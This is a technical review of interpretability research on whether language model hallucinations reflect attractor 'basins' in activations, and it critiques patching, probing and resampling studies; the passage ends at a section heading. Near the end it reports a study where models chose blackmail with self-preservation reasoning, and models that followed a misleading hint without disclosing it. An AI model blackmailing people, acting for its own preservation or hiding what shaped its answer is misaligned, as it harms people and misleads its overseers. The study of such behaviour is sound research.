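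The study therefore doesn't establish that false answers are harder to change than correct ones. A better test would identify the patched prompts, keep the text before the patch fixed, and run an equal number of unpatched continuations from the same point.

### Text as the explanation for commitment

Even if models reliably turned out to rarely abandon a false answer, this could be explained without a basin in activation space, because the false answer is already in the text. Language models learn to continue texts consistently, and a text that names Yangon as the capital of Myanmar usually goes on to describe Yangon. In an unmodified run, the text determines all the activations, so they would be the same if a person had typed "Yangon".

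*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions in their first token more than 95 per cent of the time. Many of these answers were wrong, and the models then justified them with false statements that they often identified as false when the statements were presented separately.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, and in an 8-billion-parameter model it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti used answers that contained both true and false claims to reduce the effect of difficult topics. Neighbouring claims may still be difficult for the same reason, so the earlier error may not explain all of the increase.

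Differences between activations after the fork don't rule out this explanation either. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) had models process a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. In three models, the activations for the two answers diverged in direction, even though the experimenters had supplied both answers. The effect didn't appear in Qwen2 1.5B, an earlier relative of the model Akarlar used.

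In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for factual questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another. They took the last token's activation from the successful prompt, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, and put it into the failing run before the model had written any of its answer. In eight models, this made the first token of the correct answer the top choice in 56 to 89 per cent of cases. Activations from a different question did so in at most 12 per cent.

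These rates are much higher than the correction rates in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, which suggests that false answers aren't always hard to correct before the model writes them. The comparison is rough, though, because Ruscio and Thompson counted first tokens rather than whole answers, and an activation that late in the network may already contain the answer.

A correct first token doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because some names start with the same token. In a separate experiment, Ruscio and Thompson edited the final activation directly to favour the correct first token. The models then wrote that token in 83 to 93 per cent of the failed cases, but completed the answer correctly in only 31 to 38 per cent.

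### Separating the text from the internal state

Testing for a basin requires two runs with the same text but different internal states. Huang and Liu (2026) produced such runs in *When Every Choice Is Correct* by asking Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30 and intervening just before it answered. The model normally chose 17. They changed the activation of one neuron at the last token before the answer, then removed the change. The model still wrote "1" first, but followed it with "5" instead of "7".

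Since both runs had the same text after the first digit, only the key-value cache could account for the different second digit. Huang and Liu confirmed this by swapping the affected cache entries between the runs, which also swapped the answers. They then swapped only the entries from two of the layers and measured how far "7" led "5" in log probability:

| Run | Lead of 7 before the swap | Lead after the swap | Answer after the swap |
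|---|---|---|---|
| Original, answer 17 | +0.390 | +0.104 | 17 |
| Edited, answer 15 | −0.030 | +0.257 | 17 |

The swap moved the lead by almost the same amount in both directions, but the answer changed in only one, because the run where it did started much closer to a tie. Someone who counted only changed answers might conclude that 17 had the deeper basin. Comparing how hard it is to corrupt an answer with how hard it is to correct one therefore requires runs that start equally far from a tie.

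The experiment shows that changing a model's internal state can change its answer while the text stays the same, but such changes may be rare. Huang and Liu chose this prompt because, across 199 measured conditions on 18 prompts, it was the only one where an edit had changed the top answer. The gap between the two digits' scores changed gradually as they strengthened the edit, so the answer switched suddenly from 17 to 15 because the higher-scoring digit was always chosen.

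Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment…*, used a similar control over longer texts. They had Llama 3.1 8B process the same answers twice, once under instructions to write as a terse nurse and once as an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. Replacing the cache entries from the nurse run with those from the graduate run still moved a late layer's activations towards those typical of the graduate. Because the team replaced entries at every token, the control doesn't show whether the shift would last once the replacements stopped.

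The team also found that a push on a single late layer disappeared by the next token, which they describe as the model restoring its state. But the model computes a new activation for each token, so the push could disappear from that layer without anything pulling the activation back.

An experiment combining these methods could separate the two explanations. The experimenter would patch the last token of the Myanmar prompt, at varying strengths, with an activation from a differently worded question that the model answers correctly, and then stop patching. The patched and unpatched runs would then receive the same neutral words, such as "the following place, whose name is", before the model completes the answer many times. The experimenter would record the log odds of Naypyidaw against Yangon after different numbers of neutral words.

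If there are two basins, the effect of a weak patch should fade as neutral words accumulate, and the effect of a patch strong enough to cross the boundary should grow. The curve of log odds against patch strength should therefore steepen around a threshold as more neutral words are added. If the written answer alone causes commitment, there should be no such threshold before the model names a city, and the answer should become hard to change only afterwards. Repeating the test from prompts that start equally far on either side of a tie would show whether false answers really are harder to leave than true ones.

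### What the prompt's activations predict

Akarlar also tested whether the basin is already set before the model writes anything. A linear probe used the activation of the last prompt token to predict how often each prompt would lead to a false answer. At layer 15, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.776, far above chance.

The 61 prompts came from six categories with very different rates of false answers. The rate averaged 89 per cent for prompts about invented people, places and theories, 50 per cent for prompts that contained a false premise, and 23 per cent for ordinary factual prompts. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting the category. Within the three largest categories, the correlations were −0.05 for invented subjects, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for factual prompts, and none was statistically significant.

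A prompt's category alone predicts its rate better than the probe does. If we use the paper's table to predict each prompt's rate as the average for the other prompts in its category, the correlation is 0.84. The activations clearly distinguish kinds of prompt, but this experiment doesn't show that they contain information about which basin a particular prompt will lead to.

Akarlar also grouped the activations into five clusters and named one the "saddle" cluster, because nearly all of its prompts led to both correct and false answers. All 13 prompts in that cluster have false premises, so similar wording could explain why they are close together. The clustering doesn't test whether the region contains a saddle point.

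### Averages used as concept attractors

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Sotirios Chytas and Vikas Singh propose that a model's layers act as contractive maps, which bring any two points closer together by at least some fixed factor. Applying the same contractive map repeatedly moves every starting point toward the same fixed point, or attractor. On this view, prompts about Harry Potter would approach one attractor and prompts about Python another.

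To support this, Chytas and Singh fit a single map, V → MV + t, to each concept. They choose M, t and the number of repetitions so that the map brings the prompts' starting activations as close as possible to their activations at a later layer. But they allow only contractive maps, so the fitted map has an attractor whatever the model does. For example, suppose the real rule is x → 2x, which takes 1 to 2 and 3 to 6. If the slope can be at most 0.99, the best fit is 0.99x + 2.02, which has an attractor at 202 even though the real rule moves the two points apart.

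They also report that prompts on one concept are on average much closer together at a certain later layer than at the start, and take this as a sign of contraction. But a contractive map must bring any two points closer, including an activation and a slightly perturbed copy of it, and an average over prompts on one concept doesn't show that. Perturbing activations or computing Jacobians would test it more directly. They choose a layer using the distance between clusters minus the spread within them. Like Pandey and colleagues' convergence index, this difference can grow even while each cluster spreads out, so it doesn't measure contraction either.

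In practice, their "attractor" is the average activation of many examples of a concept at one layer. To block answers about an author, they check whether the model's activation is similar to this average. To make text less toxic, they subtract the average for toxic text from the activation of every token. To translate a program, they add the average for the target programming language.

The methods need no training, and the results are often competitive:

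| Task | Measure | Concept average | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold facts about 1% of a set of invented authors | Overlap with the withheld answers (lower is better) | 0.5 | 3.3 (ECO, a trained method) |
| Withhold facts about 10% of them | Same | 19.5 | 6.9 (ECO) |
| Rewrite toxic comments | Toxicity (lower is better) | 37.7 | 39.5 (in-context vectors) |
| Generate yes-or-no questions to train a small model | The small model's accuracy (%) | 69.3 | 64.2 (ordinary sampling) |

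The method did better than ECO on the smallest set of authors but considerably worse on the largest. When making comments less toxic, it kept less of the original wording than in-context vectors, another steering method, with an overlap score of 61.3 compared with 66.0. In code translation, it scored higher than several other steering methods, with an OpenAI model as the judge. It also made two image-captioning models mention fewer objects that weren't in the picture.

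These results show that the averages are useful directions for steering, but they could be useful without being attractors. If adding the average for Python makes Python code more likely, the later layers respond to that direction, whether or not they would pull nearby activations towards the average. The steering experiments also generally change the activation at every token, so they can't show whether the model would stay near the new average after the steering stops. One could test this by adding the vector for only a few tokens and comparing the result with an unsteered run that continues the same text.

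## Stored facts that are known, missing or not produced

A model that gets a fact wrong may never have learned it, or may have learned it but failed to produce it. With ordinary facts it is hard to tell which, because nobody knows exactly what a model learned in training. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) therefore taught a model invented facts. They conclude that each stored fact has its own basin, and that a model makes up an answer when its activation lies outside all of them.

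### Teaching a model invented facts

The team made up 1,600 identifiers, E000000 to E001599, and gave each a random five-digit code. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers and 2,048 dimensions, to answer each identifier with its code. They froze the original weights and trained small additions called LoRA adapters. An adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, this means training about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

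One version had adapters only in the attention query and key matrices, another only in the value matrices, a third only in the feed-forward networks, and a fourth in all of these. When every training example had the same wording, all four versions recalled every code, but rephrasing the question reduced recall to zero. The team then trained new adapters with 53 wordings, some of which included irrelevant sentences. They also tested whether each version could read a code from the prompt when the identifier had not appeared in training.

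| Adapter | Reads codes from the prompt, one wording (%) | Recalls codes, 53 wordings (%) | Reads codes from the prompt, 53 wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 99.5 | 12 | 95 |
| Values | 92 | 53 | 53 |
| Feed-forward | 39 | 100 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 100 | 0 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward networks create basins for the codes, and that deep basins stop the model from using its context. But no training example had the answer in the prompt, so the model may have learned to answer from the identifier alone. If adding some training examples of copying from the prompt restored the model's use of context without harming recall, the two would not inherently conflict.

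### When the stored code and the prompt disagree

The team next gave the model a prompt containing a different code from the one it had learned. After training with one wording, the model never gave the learned code. The query-and-key version copied the prompt's code 99.5 per cent of the time. The feed-forward version did so 59 per cent of the time and otherwise gave neither code, sometimes writing one with only the last digit wrong, such as 98259 for 98255.

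After training with 53 wordings, the model's first digit matched the learned code about 77 per cent of the time, but by the fifth digit the match rate was close to chance. The output entropy (the entropy of the next-token probabilities) stayed flat throughout, so it did not reflect this drop in accuracy.

Liang and colleagues attribute the errors to two competing pulls. They compared activations in these runs with those from a run in which the model recalled the learned code and a run in which it followed the prompt. After varied training, the activations were much closer to the recall run at every layer and every digit, but that was not enough for the model to get the later digits right. The comparison is also uneven because the adapter was switched off in the run where the model followed the prompt, so any general effect of the adapter would look like a pull towards the learned code.

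### Distance to the nearest stored fact

To locate a fact's supposed basin, the team averaged the last layer's activations for one identifier over several wordings, at the point where the model predicts the first digit. They call this average, mᵢ, the basin centre. The margin of an activation h is its distance to the nearest centre,

δ = minᵢ ‖h − mᵢ‖,

and the gap is how much farther away the second-nearest centre is. Suppose there are two centres, at (0, 0) and (6, 8). An activation at (0.6, 0.8) is 1 unit from the first and 9 from the second, so its margin is 1 and its gap is 8. An activation at (12, 0) is 12 units from the first and 10 from the second, which gives a margin of 10 and a gap of 2. The first activation looks like a stored fact, and the second does not.

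The team measured these quantities for 450 queries:

| Query | Number | Correct (%) | Mean entropy | Mean margin | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained identifier | 200 | 100 | 0.000 | 22.0 | 111.4 |
| Trained identifier, new wording | 50 | 100 | 0.000 | 34.9 | 97.3 |
| Trained identifier, conflicting code in the prompt | 50 | 32 | 0.111 | 102.2 | 39.5 |
| Untrained identifier | 100 | 0 | 0.382 | 133.1 | 9.4 |
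| Untrained identifier, code in the prompt | 50 | 0 | 0.486 | 149.8 | 4.1 |

They then compared how well margin and entropy distinguished correct from incorrect answers, on these codes and on two sets of ordinary questions put to the original model without an adapter:

| Test | AUC of margin | AUC of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 450 queries about codes | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| 196 questions about capitals, languages and continents | 1.000 | 0.622 |
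| TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.858 | 0.656 |

Liang and colleagues emphasise that using entropy to reject every made-up code would also reject 99.5 per cent of the correct ones, while using margin would reject none of the correct ones. This comparison is harsh, because a single very confident error can determine the entropy threshold. Entropy had an AUC of 0.981 on the same queries.

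In the test on codes, 150 of the 184 wrong answers concerned untrained identifiers. Margin therefore mostly had to distinguish trained identifiers from untrained ones, which a list of the 1,600 identifiers would do perfectly. Margin did much worse on conflicts, with an AUC below 0.75, even though the nearest centre belonged to the right identifier in 96 per cent of cases. The paper also contradicts itself about the training data, stating in one place that it had no examples of refusing to answer and in another that it had 1,000, with unknown identifiers. If the model was trained on these examples, they may have taught it to separate known identifiers from unknown ones.

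The result on the 196 ordinary questions has a more serious problem. The team built centres only for the 149 questions the model answered correctly, averaging the activations from three wordings of each. The other 47 questions therefore had no centre made from their own activations.

Including the tested wording in the average could by itself produce a perfect score. Suppose that every activation is a random vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and that the average is taken over three wordings, including the tested one. A correctly answered question is then √(2/3), or 0.82, from its own centre, while any question is √(4/3), or 1.15, from another question's centre. The AUC would be 1.000, even though the vectors contain no information.

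When the team used only centres from questions about capitals, the AUC fell to 0.171 for languages and 0.528 for continents. On TruthfulQA, the score was 0.858 with centres from the 59 questions the model got right, and 0.476 with centres from the questions about capitals. A fairer test would leave each question's own activations out of the centres.

### Whether the regions around stored facts are basins

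As with the clusters in earlier sections, a short distance to a centre doesn't show that activations converge on it. Liang and colleagues call their dynamical account exact because they treat the layers as an iterated system whose fixed points are the memorised facts. But the layers have different weights, so they don't repeat the same step. Even within one feed-forward step, h → h + feedforward(h), a fixed point requires the feed-forward output to be zero, and the team doesn't report checking this.

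They do compute Jacobians in the original model. They split each Jacobian J into a symmetric part, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, and a remainder, and use the sum of the squared entries of S to measure how strongly a component shapes basins. This sum was 25 times as large for feed-forward networks as for the other components. However, squaring removes the sign, so the score can't distinguish a layer that pulls activations together from one that pushes them apart. For example, a network that turns a small change δ into −0.5δ has the same score as one that turns it into 0.5δ, but after the residual connection adds the original change, the first gives 0.5δ and the second gives 1.5δ.

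The closest the paper comes to a stability test is an experiment that added random noise to the input vectors while the feed-forward versions recalled codes. When the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent of the vector's length, the version trained on 53 wordings made no errors. At 1 per cent it made errors about 6 per cent of the time, and by 2 per cent it nearly always failed. The noise is larger than these percentages suggest, because 1 per cent in each of 2,048 coordinates adds up to a vector about 45 per cent as long as the original.

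The version trained on one wording failed 91 per cent of the time at the 1 per cent level, even though its top digit had a larger lead over the runner-up (about 21 compared with 17). The lead alone therefore can't explain the difference in stability. This is some evidence that varied training makes recall more robust, but the experiment counts wrong codes and doesn't test whether the activations return to a centre.

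Other results in the paper count against the idea that each fact has its own basin. When the feed-forward adapter was trained on one wording, the model recalled all 1,600 codes, but margin distinguished trained from untrained identifiers with an AUC of only 0.434. A model can therefore store and recall facts without this kind of separation.

The made-up codes are also little evidence of basins. Roughly a third of them matched the code of some trained identifier, 17 to 21 times as many as expected by chance. If the activation had fallen into that identifier's basin, the identifier's centre should be the one nearest to the activation. This was true of only about 16 per cent of the matches, or 5 to 6 per cent of all made-up codes. That is still far more than the 1 in 1,600 expected if distance didn't matter, so proximity may explain a few of the errors. Liang and colleagues attribute most of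 the rest to a bias in the output layer.

On a two-dimensional map of activations, 31 of 60 runs with untrained identifiers appeared to end in a stored fact's basin. Distances in the full activation space gave weaker evidence of this. Of 100 made-up codes, 91 showed no sign of being guided by any basin's centre. The other nine were still about 120 units from the nearest centre when the model chose the first digit, compared with 22 for recalled codes.

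### Confident errors in larger models

Liang and colleagues also report that larger models make fewer errors but are more often confident when they do. They count an error as confident if the output entropy is below 0.1. In their data, this requires the top token to lead the second by about 5 points. Across wrong answers, the lead roughly follows an exponential distribution, so if its average is Δ̄, the share of wrong answers that are confident is approximately

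C = exp(−5/Δ̄).

The table shows the results of this formula for the Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The last column is the error rate times the measured share.

| Parameters (billions) | Correct (%) | Average lead on wrong answers | Predicted confident share of errors (%) | Measured share (%) | Confident errors among all answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.7 | 0.86 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
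| 1.5 | 36.9 | 1.15 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 40.2 | 1.59 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 55.0 | 1.96 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 14 | 68.0 | 3.01 | 19.0 | 21.2 | 6.8 |

The formula works well here, but confident errors don't depend only on model size. SmolLM2 models made almost none at any size up to 1.7 billion parameters, and in the Falcon3 family the share of confident errors on a second set of questions fell from 3.1 to 1.1 per cent between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Users would also want to know what share of confident answers are wrong, which could fall even as C rises if confident correct answers increase faster.

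The formula depends only on the scores, so it fits equally well whether or not facts have basins. The claim that margin becomes more informative as models grow comes from toy networks that memorised 500 codes. At width 16, unfamiliar inputs were 1.2 times as far from the nearest centre as familiar ones. At width 256 they were 153 times as far, but accuracy had fallen from 90 to 55 per cent. To detect confident errors in real language models, the team used a linear probe instead of margin. The probe had an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.54 for entropy.

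### A basin for false answers

In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) propose nearly the opposite, that false answers fall into a basin and correct ones stay outside it. The centre of the basin at each layer, μ, is the average activation for prompts with almost no content, such as "The" or "Hello". They suggest that activations drift towards this default state when the model loses information from its context.

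They define the basin as a ball around μ with two properties: activations that enter it stay inside in later layers, and activations inside it give the same predictions whatever the context. A layer f is "radially contractive" if

‖f(h) − μ′‖ ≤ α‖h − μ‖, with α < 1,

where μ′ is the next layer's centre. If α is 0.9, ten such layers reduce the distance to 35 per cent of its original value. Like the low-loss tube, this definition allows each layer its own region.

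Their proof that layers contract is less convincing. It combines the largest factors by which normalisation, attention and the feed-forward network can stretch a difference into

α = L_norm(1 + L_attention + L_feedforward).

With values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, α is 1.8, so the layer may expand differences. Cherukuri and Varshney argue that a small enough ball brings α below 1, but shrinking the ball may not reduce these factors enough. Their proof also applies normalisation after the addition, whereas the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models they tested normalise the input to each computation.

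The theory predicts that the shape of the basin depends on how many answers are valid. With one valid answer, false answers should collapse towards a point while correct ones stay spread out. With many valid answers, both groups should be widely spread. The measure is the variance of activations for correct answers divided by the variance for false ones:

| Task | Valid answers | Variance ratio |
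|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1 | 1.8 to 10 |
| Summaries | Practically unlimited | 1.0 and 1.5 |
| Questions about misconceptions | About 2 to 5 | 1.2 and 1.4 |

These ratios fit the verbal prediction but not the theorem meant to support it. Under the theorem, the ratio is at least C log₂(A + 1), where A is the number of valid answers. For a fixed C, this bound is lowest for factual questions and grows without limit for summaries. The measured ratios show the opposite trend, so C would have to vary between tasks in a way the theorem doesn't specify.

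The detection results depend on the model. In two small Llama models and one small Qwen model, an activation's distances to the average correct and average false activations separated correct from false answers to factual questions in the HaluEval dataset with an AUC of about 0.98. For the same models, the AUC was 0.66 to 0.68 on summaries and 0.74 to 0.77 on TruthfulQA. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B showed the reverse order, with AUCs of 0.57 and 0.70 on HaluEval but 0.94 for both on TruthfulQA. The theory doesn't explain this reversal.

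These tests also define the centre as the average of activations labelled false instead of the average for empty prompts, so they don't test the basin as defined. On another dataset, MuSiQue, the smallest Llama model reached an AUC of 1.000 after its first layer, which is too early for much reasoning about facts. The prompt templates for HaluEval and MuSiQue include an answer, so the wording or length of the answers may separate the groups.

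Cherukuri and Varshney report that moving activations towards the false-answer centre raised the probability of hallucination more than moving them in random directions did. But they estimated this probability with a classifier trained to distinguish the two groups of activations, so moving an activation towards the false-answer centre would raise the estimate even if the written answers got no worse. The tests that changed activations during generation used only five prompts.

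### Correct answers that a thousand samples miss

A model may store a fact and still almost never give it in an answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this by scoring many candidate answers to a question. It defines the model's knowledge of the question, K, as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

The researchers compared scores based on the model's output with one based on its activations. The output scores were the probability of the model writing the answer, with and without a correction for length, and the probability of it calling the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activation after the model had read the question and answer. They trained the probe on questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, pairing each correct answer with a wrong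 one sampled at high temperature, to teach the probe to compare answers rather than detect which questions the model knows.

One question for Gemma 2 9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | Nearly 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
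| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | Nearly 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer is higher for the correct one in three pairs, the probability of calling the answer correct is higher in five, and the probe's score is higher in all eight.

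Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best output score. The increase ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1. For 56 per cent of the questions, none was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9 per cent of all questions. The figure was 7.2 per cent under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy to 23.7 per cent, from 21.2 per cent with greedy decoding. When the correct answer was always among the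 candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent.

Sampling from that prompt will practically never produce these answers, and the probe's success doesn't show that the model was close to producing them. The probe scores an activation computed after someone has supplied the answer, but generation starts from one that reflects only the question, and recognising an answer may be much easier than finding it.

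The probe might also respond to an answer's style. Its positive training examples exactly matched answers in a database, while its negative examples were wrong answers the model wrote. Using the correct answers from other questions as decoys would test this, because they have the same style but are wrong for the question being asked. A simple preference for likely answers can't explain the result, since the model hardly ever wrote the answers in question.

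### Reaching the answer with another prompt

Later work suggests that many such answers are reachable with a different prompt. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model can usually supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They count it as known if the model usually answers four questions about it correctly, two of which ask for the fact in reverse.

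GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Models like these failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without written reasoning and 11 to 12 per cent with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and 5 to 20 per cent of those that weren't stored. Calderon and colleagues suggest that "hidden" knowledge may often be knowledge the model can recall only in some contexts.

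Part of the gap between the number of facts stored and the number known comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 95 per cent chance of passing each test, 99.75 per cent of facts would count as stored and only 81 per cent as known. But the definitions can't easily explain why rare facts are much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 per cent of facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5 per cent from popular ones, but directly recalled only 63.3 per cent of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6 per cent of the stored popular ones.

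Giving a model the first token of the correct answer, which may be a word or part of a word, can be enough for it to complete the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a different paper from Ruscio and Thompson's of the same name. Across 16 models, supplying the token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Random first tokens lowered accuracy. Because the method changes the written text, the result fits the text-based explanation of commitment.

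The first token also reveals something about the answer. Someone who knows that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared the correct start with a wrong start that fit the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. In four models, the correct start led to a more confident continuation in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

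This preference is too weak for the model to find the answer unaided. When the team had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, at least one led to a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions. But the model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the correct one, so choosing the most confident continuation improved accuracy only a little.

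## Resampling from points along a text: where the answer is settled

Sok and colleagues corrected many answers by supplying a single token at the start. To find which tokens inside a longer text matter this much, researchers complete the text many times from each of many points along it and estimate the distribution of outcomes at each point. This method doesn't rely on activations, so it is a useful check on geometric claims.

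### Swapping one token at a time

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The model first wrote one answer with its reasoning. At each position in that text, the team took the ten most likely tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5 per cent, and sampled 30 completions from each. A second model then extracted the final answers.

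Suppose the question is how many days the first three months of 1900 had. The right answer is 90, because 1900 was not a leap year. The model has written "1900 was", and two next tokens are likely:

| Next token | Probability | Completions that answer 90 |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.75 | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| a | 0.25 | 3 of 30 (10%) |

Before the model picks a token, the probability that it will answer 90 is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If it picks "a", the probability drops to 10 per cent, and only completions that correct the mistake still reach 90. Bigelow and colleagues call such a token a forking token.

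An answer's probability before a token is always the average of its probabilities after each possible token, weighted by how likely each token is, so on average it neither rises nor falls as the model writes. By the end of the text, though, one answer has a probability of 100 per cent, so every outcome distribution must narrow to a single answer somewhere along the way. The experiment can show whether this happens suddenly or gradually.

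In one text, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on it nearly always answered Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. This fork is unsurprising because "Mia" is the first word of the wrong answer, as in the Yangon example. Other forks are harder to explain. In one maths problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

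### How common forks are

The team looked for forks in two ways. They measured how far the outcome distribution had moved from its starting value at each position, and used a statistical model to find sudden changes. They also estimated the chance that ordinary sampling would get through the text without picking a token that leads to a very different outcome distribution. If hₜ is the combined probability of such tokens at position t, this survival probability is

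S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

In the leap-year example, a text that continues with "not" has a hazard h of 0.25 at that point, so S is 0.75. Ten more positions with hazards of 0.05 would reduce S to 0.45. These values come from multiplying together one minus each hazard. The paper prints the formula as one minus the product of the hazards, which would stay close to 1 and doesn't match its falling curves. With two possible answers, the paper's threshold for "very different" is a shift of about 42 percentage points.

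| Task | Texts with a sudden change (%) | Average survival (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0 | 20 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63 | 30 |
| Maths, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30 | 33 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 27 | 18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43 | 13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32 | 26 |
| Stories with one of two given endings | 7 | 27 |

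The two measures disagree most on the coin task, where no text changed suddenly but few would have survived. They can disagree this way because survival also counts tokens that the model could have written but didn't.

However, the low survival figures may be partly noise. The team weighted each completion by its probability, even though sampling already produces likely completions more often. With this weighting, a completion with a log probability of −20 counts 148 times as much as one with −25. A single completion can therefore dominate a distribution built from 30 completions, and two such distributions can differ greatly by chance.

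### Whether activations predict the outcome

The analysis took about a million tokens per text, so the team tested only 30 texts for each task. Reading the outcome distribution from activations would take much less computation. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues trained a linear probe to do this for ten maths questions, using one activation at a time from a Llama model with three billion parameters.

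As a control, they trained another probe on the activations of a Gemma model that had read the same text. At layer 8, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, and Llama's activations added a little more. Some of that advantage may arise because Llama's activations have more dimensions, which gives the probe more inputs.

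The team tested the probes on held-out token positions rather than on new questions. Neighbouring tokens in a text have nearly the same outcome distribution, so a probe can do well by identifying which part of the text a token comes from. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer on new questions. Linear probes on single activations did little better than chance, but a probe that combined activations from many tokens succeeded.

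Zur and colleagues also tested whether steering works best before the answer is settled. For one question, the correct answer was "3% profit", but at token 114 the model wrote "loss", after which it almost always answered "3% loss". They built a steering vector from the average activations of texts that ended in the correct answer and texts that didn't. When they added it to every token from some point onwards, the model often gave the correct answer if they started before token 114, and almost never if they started later. Across positions, the logarithm of steering success correlated at 0.57 with the logarithm of the correct answer's probability without steering.

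This could be because the model entered a basin at "loss", but saturation would also produce it. The same shift in an answer's log odds changes its probability much less near 1 per cent than near 50 per cent, so steering can seem to fail even when its effect on the log odds hasn't changed. The word "loss" also remains in the text even if the activations change.

### Resampling whole sentences

Reasoning texts are often too long to resample at every token, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled at each sentence instead. For each of ten hard maths problems, they chose one correct and one incorrect solution written by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared the answers in 100 completions that kept it with those in completions where the model replaced it with something different in meaning.

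They also tried forced answering, which uses less compute. This method cuts the text off and immediately asks the model for its final answer. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effect when the model could continue reasoning.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Counting four binary digits for each of the five digits gives 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the answer is 19. Suppose the model decides to check by converting the number to decimal. If it is forced to answer at that moment, it may still answer 20, but if it continues, nearly every completion may reach 19. Resampling would then show that the answer was settled when the model chose to convert, while forced answering would show that it was settled later, during the calculation.

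Removing a sentence doesn't always remove its content, because the model may write the same thing later. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the content stayed out of the text. Their scenario gave models an opportunity to blackmail someone. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

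The source of a replacement sentence also mattered. Handwritten objections to blackmail had little effect on the outcome, but objections the model produced when resampled had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

Some answers depend on many points in a text rather than a single fork. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and kept 40 reasoning texts that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, gave the model longer and longer portions of these texts, and sampled 100 completions each time. The share that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, which fits poorly with a picture of one sharp basin boundary. The hint had biased many small choices, and had also made the model write "Wait" 30 per cent less often.

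### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

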